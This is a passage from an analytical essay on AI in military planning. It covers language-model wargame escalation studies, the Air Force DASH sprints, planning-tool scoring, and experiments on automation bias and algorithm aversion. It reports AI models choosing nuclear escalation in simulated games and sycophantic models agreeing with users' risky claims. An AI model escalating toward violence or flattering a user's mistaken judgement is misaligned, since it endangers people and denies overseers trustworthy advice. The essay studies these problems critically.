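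A wargame designer would rarely write that exact sentence, but designers do write "this is a simulation" or "you are taking part in an exercise", which may also affect how models behave. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the consequences were real, so their results may not be comparable with those of a game labelled as an exercise. Chupilkin's baseline average of 21 out of 100 is also fairly reluctant, which does not fit well with the view that models are eager for war. He warns against reading it as evidence that the models are safe for military use.

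### Why do the models escalate?

Many specialists suspect that the models' behavior comes from their training text. Panda and Reddie point out that the classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, while much less has been written about ending a nuclear war early or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts seldom appear in training data. Rivera and colleagues had proposed a similar explanation and said that it needed testing.

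Training text plausibly contributes to escalation by language models, but it can't be the only cause. According to historical work that Rivera and colleagues cite, computer-run wargames produced more nuclear use than human ones long before language models existed, and those programs were not trained on books about strategy. League and Dawson's players also found peaceful solutions until Red was given a goal, so training text did not make escalation automatic, though it may well shape what a model does once it has a goal.

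Goals and the menu of actions are harder to separate. The table sorts the games by both.

| | Players choose from a menu | Players write their own moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The designer sets goals | Payne: tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games. Rivera and colleagues: none by GPT-4 or Claude 2, rare for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat | League and Dawson, third version: nuclear use |
| The players set their own goals | Little evidence | League and Dawson, first two versions: no war |

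Nuclear use does not require a menu, since it also occurred in League and Dawson's third version, which had none. A menu and goals together are not enough to cause it either, given the record of GPT-4 and Claude 2. The table lacks a game with a menu but no set goals. Rivera and colleagues tried some variations of this kind but say they did not sufficiently study models without conflicting goals.

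League and Dawson propose an inexpensive experiment that would fill all four boxes using one fixed model and one scenario, in a few hundred runs. With 300 runs, 150 would include set goals and 150 would not. If about half the games ended in nuclear use, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the two groups by six percentage points. An effect as large as the one they think they saw would be obvious.

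Safety training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful answers, seems to reduce escalation. GPT-4-Base, which had no such training, was by far the most violent model in its study, but it was also worse at following instructions. Payne suggests that safety training kept GPT-5.2 restrained until a deadline meant it would lose if it held back, and even then it stopped short of choosing all-out war. He says he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI. Panda and Reddie describe his hypothesis as the opposite, that the training makes models more likely to escalate.

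Of these explanations, the instructions have the best evidence. Adding a goal, a president's priorities or a sentence about testing changed how the same model behaved. But different models also behaved differently under identical instructions, so the instructions are not a complete explanation either.

### People escalate in games too

It is unfair to judge machine players against governments' record of not using nuclear weapons since 1945, because nobody dies in a wargame. Games also push human players towards action, as mentioned earlier, and Panda and Reddie observe anecdotally that human wargames overstate the willingness to use nuclear weapons.

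In the Taiwan game, the clearest difference between the experts and the models was that human teams that began with calming steps were more likely than most of the simulated ones to stay calm. Even so, 65 per cent of these human teams took aggressive steps in the second move, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4 and about 85 per cent for the other two models. Over 90 per cent of both the human and simulated teams that started aggressively took aggressive steps again.

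Nobody appears to have run Payne's scenarios with officers under his rules. Some officers would probably also use nuclear weapons if the scoring rewarded it and the briefing threatened annihilation. Until someone runs that test, his 95 per cent figure, which comes from three models in one demanding game, can't show that the models are more warlike than people.

### What a planner can take from a machine Red

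A machine playing Red is most useful for finding moves that nobody on the staff had considered. If it fires rockets at a road junction behind a wood, Blue's officers can check whether the rockets have the range and whether the junction matters. If the move would work, it is worth planning for, however the machine chose it. For this purpose, the machine doesn't have to play like a human commander, and the staff don't need a large number of runs.

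However, a language model's bias affects how often Red makes the move, as the earlier arithmetic showed. If the model fires at the junction in 80 of 100 runs, a staff should not move air defences away from the bridge because of that figure.

Practice can mislead in the same way. A Blue staff that played GPT-5.2 without a deadline would have concluded that it could push Red hard at little risk, as the other models appeared to before GPT-5.2 struck. An organiser can guard against this between games by adding a deadline to Red's instructions, removing its goal, or using another company's model. If Blue's preferred plan still works after those changes, the staff has more reason to trust it. If changing a single sentence in Red's instructions reverses the result, the commander should know that before choosing a plan.

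The language of the instructions may also matter. League and Dawson cite research in which models questioned in the language of a country with tight press control gave answers friendlier to its government. It is not known whether a model playing China as the Red side behaves differently when instructed in Mandarin, but a planner could test this in an afternoon.

Some designers try to make machine players behave like the governments they represent. *Playing the Adversary* (National Security Institute, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which NATO defence attachés played an Arctic crisis against a Russian side run by an off-the-shelf AI model. The organisers, at George Mason University, added a weighted model of Russian priorities, institutional influences and limits on escalation. They wanted to know whether the result could credibly simulate a state.

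Such a game makes Red's assumptions visible, so a specialist on Russia can dispute a particular weight. But attachés could find Red convincing even if it is wrong, because they may share the designers' view of Moscow. A real Russian decision that surprised both groups would have looked unconvincing in the game. A harder test would give the model past crises it is unlikely to recognise, then compare its choices with what the government did and what specialists predicted beforehand.

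Panda and Reddie recommend that people play Red, the adversary, and use a language model to help them think through how Red could respond. An officer who has studied the enemy chooses among the model's options and explains the choice. After the game, Blue's players can question that officer about, for example, why Red held back its reserve.

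## Do planners with AI produce better plans than planners without it?

In a US Air Force experiment in September 2025, 97 per cent of the plans from the best AI tool were viable, compared with 48 per cent of the plans that people wrote without AI. This is reasonable evidence that software can quickly produce workable options for a short, well-defined problem. The experiment doesn't show whether officers write better plans when they use the software, because the Air Force has not published a viability score for people and software working together. In other kinds of work, people with AI usually do better than people alone, but on average they do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

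### How software builds and ranks a plan

Like a staff, a course-of-action generator starts with what the commander wants to achieve, the forces available and the limits on using them. A person or a language model first has to put these into a form the software can process. For the river crossing described earlier, the commander's intent might become "two battalions across by sunrise, with fuel for another day", and the limits would include the weight each bridge and track can bear.

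The program then combines three crossing sites, four start times and five ways of dividing the battalions into 60 candidate plans. It discards any that break a limit, such as a plan that uses the floating bridge before the engineers can finish it. It gives each remaining plan a score based on estimated results such as time, losses and fuel.

Suppose the northern bridge scores 0.9 for speed and 0.5 for safety, and the southern ford scores 0.6 and 0.9. If speed is weighted at 70 per cent and safety at 30, the bridge ranks first, by 0.78 to 0.69. If they are weighted equally, the ford ranks first, by 0.75 to 0.70. An officer who doesn't know the weights can't tell why the bridge came first.

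Generators differ mainly in how they do the middle steps. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a South Korean proposal, distinguishes systems that follow written rules from those that learn from data. Officers can trace a rule-based system's reasoning, whereas a learned model is faster but much harder to explain. A newer option is to use a language model, as COA-GPT does. It accepts mission information as text or images and returns plans within seconds, according to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025). The generator for armoured units in *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) instead searches step by step for better starting positions and tests them by simulation. It could show a commander the results so far while the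 search continues.

None of these methods can account for a limit that nobody has entered, such as the farm track's weight limit, however many plans they generate.

### The Air Force's sprints

The Air Force has tested such tools in a series of short events in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software developers build the tools there alongside the battle managers who will use them. Battle managers direct aircraft, sensors and weapons during a fight and often have only minutes to plan a strike, whereas an Army staff spends days or weeks on its seven-step process.

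The sprints follow a model that divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. The first three sprints covered one decision each. A later event, MASH (the M stands for "multi-decision"), combined the three decisions.

| Event | What the tools did | Software teams | Users |
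| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forerunner, September 2024 | Generated courses of action | 8 industry, 1 military | US Air Force |
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Worked out what could be done about a target or other object | 4 industry, 1 military | US and Canadian |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Matched weapons to targets | 6 industry, 1 military | US Air Force |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generated courses of action | 6 industry, 1 military | US, Canadian and British |
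| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 6 industry, 1 military | US Air Force and Space Force |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action | Number not published | US Air Force and Space Force |

In DASH 1, the battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. Henley (2025) reported for the Air Force, in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, that the human-machine team's average decision time fell to about a seventh of what it had been. The other results were for the software itself, which responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with a similar error rate.

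Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the DASH series, told reporters that in DASH 2 the software took roughly eight seconds to produce ten options, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from his figures that the software produced options about 400 times faster. But Claude also said that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable".

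In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, said the machines were 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. His figures differ from the earlier ones, since sixteen minutes is 120 times as long as eight seconds and ten options are about three times as many as three. The two men may have been describing different tools or different parts of the test, but the Air Force has not reconciled the figures.

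Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An operator reviewing all of one tool's solutions in that hour would have had about 0.6 seconds for each. Past a certain point, a battle manager benefits much more from a good ranking of the options than from more options.

The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the software was about as accurate as people. That is compatible with Claude's warning, since people make mistakes too. Claude's example of a faulty option, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a target under cloud. An operator has to know the weapon well to catch that error. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent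 of the time, and Ohlund said that correcting a single algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent.

The tools also gave some operators new ideas, a benefit that counting valid options doesn't measure. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he automatically thinks of aircraft when he needs to investigate something, but that a space system might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He valued the software for suggesting options he "wouldn't have otherwise thought of".

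### The 97 per cent

DASH 3 came closest to the staff planning described in earlier sections. Crews and software had to combine aircraft, ships, jammers and other systems into a sequence of actions, for example to protect a drifting Navy vessel. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of those made by people. People typically took around 19 minutes, while the software took less than a minute.

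Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the crews under stress and given them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also used unclassified stand-ins for their usual systems and data. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that other participants were more senior.

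Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents. People forgot or misremembered parts of them under pressure, while the best tools retained everything. But the company with the best tool had cleaned the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Part of the 97 per cent is therefore due to human preparation, and a headquarters would need someone to repeat that work whenever its data changed.

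The result is relevant to a crisis, because tired crews can also face unfamiliar problems in war. It is less relevant to a staff with two days to plan a kind of operation that it has rehearsed for years. None of the tools was ready for operational use, according to Ohlund, and generating courses of action is only one of the 13 battle-management decisions.

The test also provides little evidence on whether developers have fixed the kind of error that Claude described. The simulation did not fully include weather, so the organisers announced closed airfields and delays by hand. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning outputs that a model makes up, but choosing an existing weapon that is unsuitable in cloud would not count as a hallucination.

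First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen told Henley that she began DASH 3 sceptical of using such technology for decisions. She came to trust it more because some of its plans were "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. Her trust seems reasonable if she could complete the rest. Henley reports that trust rose among the operators generally, but gives no measurements. More trust would be desirable only if operators also rejected the faulty plans.

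### Three tools in a row

MASH tested whether three tools from different companies could work together. The first recommended actions against a target, the second ranked the weapons that could carry them out, and the third added the supporting forces. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) passed data between them.

Errors can accumulate in such a chain. If each of the three tools is right 90 per cent of the time, and a mistake at any stage spoils the plan, about 73 per cent of the plans will be sound. If each tool is right 97 per cent of the time, about 91 per cent will be sound. An operator who checks the weapon before the third tool starts work can stop an error from spreading, but the check makes planning somewhat slower.

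Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, but with the tool completed five or six in that time. The team had also had a week's practice by then, and the developers had been improving the software, so his account suggests a large gain in speed but doesn't show how much came from the AI. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (July 2026), Ohlund said that early trends resembled the previous results and that analysis was continuing.

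In September, the Air Force published an account of the July sprint, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. It reports that AFRL software measured each run in real time, with and without the companies' tools. Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's part, said the event showed that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's mental resources. The account gives no figures for speed, workload or plan quality.

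### What the scores leave out

The 97 per cent in DASH 3 is the best tool's score, while the 48 per cent is typical human performance. Even if seven tools were equally good, one would come out on top by luck. If all seven were no better than the people, and judges scored 20 plans from each, the best tool would score a little over 60 per cent on average. That is far below 97, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But without the other tools' scores, nobody outside the programme can tell whether good planning software is now common or one company did exceptionally well.

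Comparing the best software with typical people is partly justified, because the Air Force can copy its best tool to every crew but not its best officer. But it should test the winning tool again on new problems before relying on the score.

The published accounts do not identify the judges in DASH 3 or indicate whether they knew which plans came from software. In the 2024 forerunner, members of the organising team assessed the tools' speed, correctness and completeness, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation*. At MASH, the operators acted as evaluators while the developers sat directly behind them, according to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. Although this arrangement helps developers improve software quickly, it is poorly suited to impartial scoring.

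Experienced planners disagree, so it matters who does the judging. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), four qualified planners graded material from the same planning briefs against pass-or-fail requirements. Their agreement was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Different judges might have put the Air Force's 48 per cent noticeably higher or lower.

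In DASH 1, the crews always worked without the software first, so they had more practice by the time they used it. Having half the crews start with the software would separate the effect of the software from the effect of practice.

DASH 2 compared people using the tools with people working without them, and AFRL's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance, workload and teamwork. The Air Force may therefore already have much of the answer. But AFRL does not appear to have published a technical report on the series that gives the number of crews, the scoring rules or, most importantly, the quality of the teams' final plans.

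### When does a team beat its better member?

An officer who reviews a machine's plans can make them better or worse. Suppose the officer rejects 80 per cent of the bad plans and 10 per cent of the good ones (both figures are invented). After rejecting a plan, the officer either writes a new one, which is viable 48 per cent of the time, as in DASH 3, or takes the machine's next option without checking it.

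| Viable plans from the machine alone | Officer writes a replacement | Officer takes the machine's next option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 78% | 85% |
| 97% | 93% | 99% |

With the better machine, the officer receives and accepts a good plan in 87.3 per cent of cases and rejects 12.1 per cent of all plans. Replacing the rejected plans adds 0.121 × 48, or 5.8 percentage points, for a total of 93 per cent. The officer improves the weaker machine's result but worsens the better machine's, because the better machine produces so few bad plans to catch.

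The last column is optimistic because it assumes that a bad first plan doesn't make the machine's second plan more likely to be bad. A tool without weather data, for example, will probably make the same mistake in all ten of its plans.

Outside the military, researchers have measured how well many such teams perform. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. On average, teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two members alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reviews this work, notes that teaming reduced performance in decision tasks and improved it in creating content. Teams also tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger member, and better than either member alone when the person was stronger. In an example from *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), AI alone was right 73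 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and the team 69 per cent.

Planning involves both creating content, such as drafting a course of action, and making decisions, such as choosing between several. The 2024 results suggest that AI would help more with drafting than with choosing, but they do not show that this pattern holds for military staffs.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked samples. Teams of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average team ahead of roughly 70 per cent of people working alone. But the teams did worse, by 0.35 standard deviations, than whichever of the person or the AI performed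 better alone.

Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, about 9 per cent, included a test of AI alone, so the second result is less certain. The Air Force, by contrast, has scores for people and for software but hardly any for the two together. The experiments also varied widely. Teams did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this does not prove the division of work caused the improvement.

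Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found more encouraging results for conversation with a language model. In their data, 667 people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two models. Alone, people got 55.5 per cent right and GPT-4o got 71 per cent. People working with GPT-4o did better than either, gaining an estimated 24 percentage points over working alone. A weaker model, which scored 39 per cent alone, still raised people's performance by 16 points, so they were not simply copying its answers.

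In a second data set, 1,621 people saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation but could not ask questions. These human-AI teams still did better on average than either people or the AI alone, but they did worse than people alone on every item the AI got wrong. A ranked list of weapons resembles this one-way advice, even when it comes with reasons. If the result carries over to planning, a battle manager should gain more from a tool that can answer "what if the cloud comes in?" than from another 300 options. This has not yet been tested with officers, whose problems seldom have a single correct answer.

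Riedl and Weidmann also found that the people who did best alone did not always do best with AI. People who were better at inferring what information the AI had worked with it more effectively, although they were no better at solving problems alone. A staff might get different results from the same tool depending on who operates it, and researchers who test only one or two crews could easily credit the software for an operator's skill.

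### Few trials with staff officers

Published controlled trials comparing staff officers' planning with and without AI are rare in any country. Park and colleagues blame security restrictions and company secrecy for the shortage of public evaluations. The Command and General Staff College game compared groups of officers, but nobody reported assigning them at random. A Brazilian Air Force project recruited volunteer military analysts for *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026), so some research with military users exists beyond the American programmes.

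The evidence is better on how language models handle an earlier part of a staff's work without help. MA-Bench tests mission analysis, in which a staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a plan. It gave 20 models ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and graded the resulting briefs against 1,257 requirements written by experts. Three of its four authors work for Scale AI, which sells planning agents.

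The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the main group of models, briefs met 58 per cent of the requirements that a document stated outright but only 33 per cent of those that a planner had to infer. They were especially weak, at 31 per cent, on what the commander still needed to know before deciding. In DASH 3, by contrast, the organisers had already defined the problem, and the best tool had carefully prepared data.

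About 60% of the failures were omissions, which makes a reviewing officer's job harder because a brief can leave out a crucial question even when every sentence in it is true. In the river crossing, the logistics officer would have to notice that nobody had asked about the fuel trucks.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs for comparison, so a score of 62 per cent could be better or worse than a real staff would achieve. They have released the documents and grading requirements, so a staff college could give the same ten crises to officers working alone and to officers working with a model, then have planners grade the briefs without knowing who wrote them.

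## How do the tools change planners' judgement?

In experiments, military people have been warier of AI advice than many critics expected. West Point cadets followed an AI's wrong advice less often than civilians did, and Israeli personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from software than when it came from people. But neither task was planning, since the cadets were identifying aircraft and the Israelis were judging targets. The most direct evidence about planning is an anecdote from one US Army War College game in 2025, and it suggests less wariness, because the team was slow to give up a flawed plan that an AI had drafted.

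The table shows where the best evidence for each proposed effect comes from.

| Proposed effect | Who took part | What they were doing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting wrong advice | West Point cadets and civilians | Identifying aircraft |
| Anchoring on the first draft | One team of Army officers | Planning in a wargame |
| Fewer distinct options | People outside the military | Solving problems with generative AI |
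| Models agreeing with users | Language models, without human subjects | Refereeing a role-playing game |
| False confidence | West Point cadets and civilians | Identifying aircraft |
| Rejecting good advice | Israeli military personnel | Approving or refusing strikes |

Only the evidence on anchoring comes from officers who were planning. Even Scale AI, which wants rapid adoption, concedes in *Agentic Warfare* that the military's pilot projects have produced "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine.

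### What is good judgement worth?

Suppose a planning tool recommends a way across the river, and a planner has to accept or reject it. Four probabilities determine how often the team ends up with a sound plan:

- *a*: the machine's recommendation is right.
- *r*: the planner accepts the recommendation when it is right.
- *d*: the planner rejects the recommendation when it is wrong.
- *h*: the planner's own fallback answer is right.

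The team succeeds when the machine is right and the planner accepts its advice. It also succeeds when the planner rejects the advice, rightly or wrongly, and the fallback works. Adding these cases gives

team accuracy = ar + a(1 − r)h + (1 − a)dh

The next table assumes that the planner accepts 95 per cent of right advice and has a fallback that works half the time.

| | Planner catches 20% of errors | Planner catches 80% of errors |
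| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine right 90% of the time | 89% | 92% |
| Machine right 60% of the time | 63% | 75% |

Catching more errors adds three percentage points with the stronger machine and twelve with the weaker one, which makes four times as many mistakes. Spotting errors therefore matters most where the machine is weakest. The machine is likely to be weak in unfamiliar scenarios, since Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* argues that military problems tend to be ambiguous and short of reliable data. Breaking Defense (2026) drew nearly the opposite lesson from the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment, in which people struggled with unfamiliar problems while the software took in a large amount of new information. But developers had prepared that information for the software, which they could not do for a situation that nobody foresaw.

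When a machine is usually right, a tendency to reject its good advice does more harm than an equal tendency to accept its bad advice. If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, accepting one percentage point more of its right advice helps the team nine times as much as catching one percentage point more of its errors. The planner in the table would have to catch 45 per cent of the errors to match the machine working alone.

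The formula treats every plan as either right or wrong and ignores the time that checking takes. It also assumes that the planner's fallback works as well on problems the machine gets wrong as on others, which is doubtful because some problems are hard for everyone. If the fallback works only 20 per cent of the time on problems the machine gets wrong, better error-spotting with the weaker machine adds about five points instead of twelve, because staff who spot a bad plan often have nothing better to replace it with.

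Finally, the formula assumes that people check a good machine as carefully as a poor one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. As a tool improves, its remaining mistakes can therefore become harder to catch.

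### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias has several plausible causes in a headquarters. Tired officers look for shortcuts, and accepting a confident answer is an easy one. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?*, by the Army research psychologist Michael Hay, adds a career motive. Commanders who trust their own judgement and are wrong may look negligent, but if they followed the AI, they can say they used the most advanced tool available.

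The main series of experiments began with *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal publication 2024), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail for seven or ten seconds and decided whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias, which then levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

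In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier trials, where a careful person could see the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all AI-advised trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians. The rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians when counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusting for differences between the groups.

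The cadets' 3.9 per cent is only 20 cases. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice rounds while the civilians scored 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. Someone who can recognise the aircraft has good reason to ignore bad advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the civilians had also taken the test in 2022, when fewer people had used AI chatbots. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz said the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

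More importantly for planners, the test covered only errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice. It could not detect errors of omission, in which someone overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. Most of the language models' failures in the MA-Bench test of mission analysis were omissions, so the best experiment on automation bias does not cover the kind of error that planning staffs may face most often.

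According to Wilcox and Metcalf, US Army strategists on a basic course used a language model in a crisis exercise on 1 July 2025, while writing American policy in response to a Chinese cyberattack. None of their proposals dealt with Taiwan, and the model's output did not mention it either. The model did not necessarily cause the omission, because the lead facilitator had noticed students leaving Taiwan out ever since it dropped out of the news.

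Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such a model cannot reason beyond patterns in its training data. A simpler explanation is that neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and nobody asked the model what was missing. Its training text contains plenty about China and Taiwan, so it might well have mentioned Taiwan if asked what the proposals had overlooked.

Experiments outside the military suggest that people also defer to language models. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes research posted by the Wharton School in which people tended to adopt AI answers uncritically. Their accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell significantly when it was wrong.

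Press reports citing US officials have blamed over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings for the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting software, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had released no findings by late November.

### Starting from the machine's draft

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first idea or number one sees, can affect even a planner who distrusts the machine. An officer may find and correct three faults in an AI's plan for the northern bridge but never consider the southern ford.

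The War College team met this problem on 18 July 2025, in a game built around US Army Pacific, the Army's headquarters for that region. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using AI because of problems in earlier games. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players realised this only after thirty minutes. Even then, one of them deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change course.

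This evidence comes from one team in one game, and Wilcox and Metcalf call it anecdotal. The team might have stuck just as firmly to a bad first draft from a respected colonel. To test whether the AI's authorship mattered, an organiser could give several staffs the same flawed draft, telling half that an AI wrote it and half that an officer did.

Planners also do not always stick to an AI's first answer. In the Taiwan exercise, the strategists' final policy was far less aggressive than the model's initial recommendation.

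### Fewer ideas across a staff

A tool can give each officer new ideas but leave the staff as a whole with fewer. Hay reports that in studies of generative AI, individuals' work became more polished but their solutions grew more alike. Hay worries that a force whose officers reach similar solutions would be easier for an enemy to predict.

Suppose that each of five officers working separately has a 20 per cent chance of thinking of moving the fuel forward the evening before. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. If all five instead work from one list written by a model, and add nothing to it, they will consider the idea only if it is on the list. They would be better off if the model listed it more than 67 per cent of the time, but much worse off if it did so only 20 per cent of the time. The staff are therefore more likely to miss ideas that the model seldom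 produces, however many options it lists.

Staffs also find ideas by talking, as when the logistics officer objected to the farm track. Hay describes NASA experiments in which some flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues and others used paper. When the cues were wrong, crews with the electronic version followed them more often and talked less before deciding. A staff that receives a finished plan may similarly skip the discussion in which someone would have mentioned the mud.

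The opposite happened at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes four exercises in the 2024–25 academic year in which a few students had a language model. The students naturally turned to one another to settle questions and refine their work, and often neglected the model. Pilots running a checklist have a narrower task than students debating a campaign, which may explain the difference. The Marine exercises also used unfamiliar software that was easy to ignore, so they cannot show how a staff would behave if the model wrote every first draft.

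### A model that agrees with its user

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, matters when a planner asks the model for a second opinion. If the operations officer writes "We can use the farm track, can't we?", a sycophantic model will agree and supply reasons.

No published experiment appears to have measured how these tools change military planners' judgement. The closest evidence is the test of language models as referees, described earlier. The models made far more errors when a player argued that a risky action was safe.

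In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft Copilot, then running GPT-4 Turbo, about military uses for language models. Copilot first answered confidently that such models could produce realistic reactions in wargames. On further questioning, it answered that they also produced nonsense and had trouble with complex scenarios. Both points were reasonable, so the change was not clearly sycophancy. But a user can't tell from a single exchange whether the model changed its answer because the objection was good or because somebody objected. Copilot also gave different suggestions when the researchers repeated a conversation on another day.

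Sycophancy undermines the reliance formula's assumption about the fallback answer. If the model repeats the planner's own mistake, the planner has no reason to reject its advice and no better answer to fall back on. The planner may also feel more certain after getting what seems like a second opinion.

An officer can check for this in a few minutes by asking about the track in two separate conversations, once as a supporter of the idea and once as an opponent. If the model agrees with the officer both times, its agreement is not evidence that the officer is right.

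### Precise numbers and fluent prose

Hay argues that people defer to AI partly because its confident, precise output makes a statistical prediction look like definitive guidance. An estimate of "73.4 per cent" seems to rest on more work than "probably", but a language model can write either without calculating anything. The Leavenworth builders' figure of 900 turns is one such number.

In the West Point experiment, the researchers described some advisers, human and AI, as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time with the first description and 4.6 per cent with the second. The description made little difference to the civilians, who changed their answers 11.7 and 11.4 per cent of the time.

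Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is sensible to consider a tool's testing record. But they had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other, which the cadets could not have known. Their response shows that a reassuring label can nearly double an adviser's influence even when the adviser is no more accurate. A headquarters that wants its officers to use such labels has to make sure they are true.

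A more direct test of false precision would give planners the same plan with rough odds in one version and precise odds in the other, but nobody appears to have done this.

### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore correct machine output, a fault called algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

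*Black Box Warfare* (2026) is the largest experimental study of the subject with military personnel. The researchers built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Yahli Shereshevsky, who conducted the work with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, summarises the results in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the expected collateral damage was high. More detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no automation bias, but Shereshevsky stresses in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that this is one study with clear limitations.

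Being less willing to approve an AI's strike may be sensible if the software is less reliable than the intelligence officers or harder to question, so closing the gap is an improvement only if the extra approvals are right. The task could also encourage more caution than planning does. Someone who refuses a strike can stop there, but a planner who refuses a draft has to write another one, often with little time left, which is a reason to accept a mediocre plan.

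An Australian experiment found that AI advice made no detectable difference. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops. The cadets controlled a simulated weapon and had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels that appeared to come from AI software, such as the name of the object the person was carrying, and some of the labels were wrong. The cadets seem to have relied on what they could see for themselves. Planners can't watch a battle that hasn't happened yet, so they may rely more on the software. A test with 81 people could also miss a modest effect.

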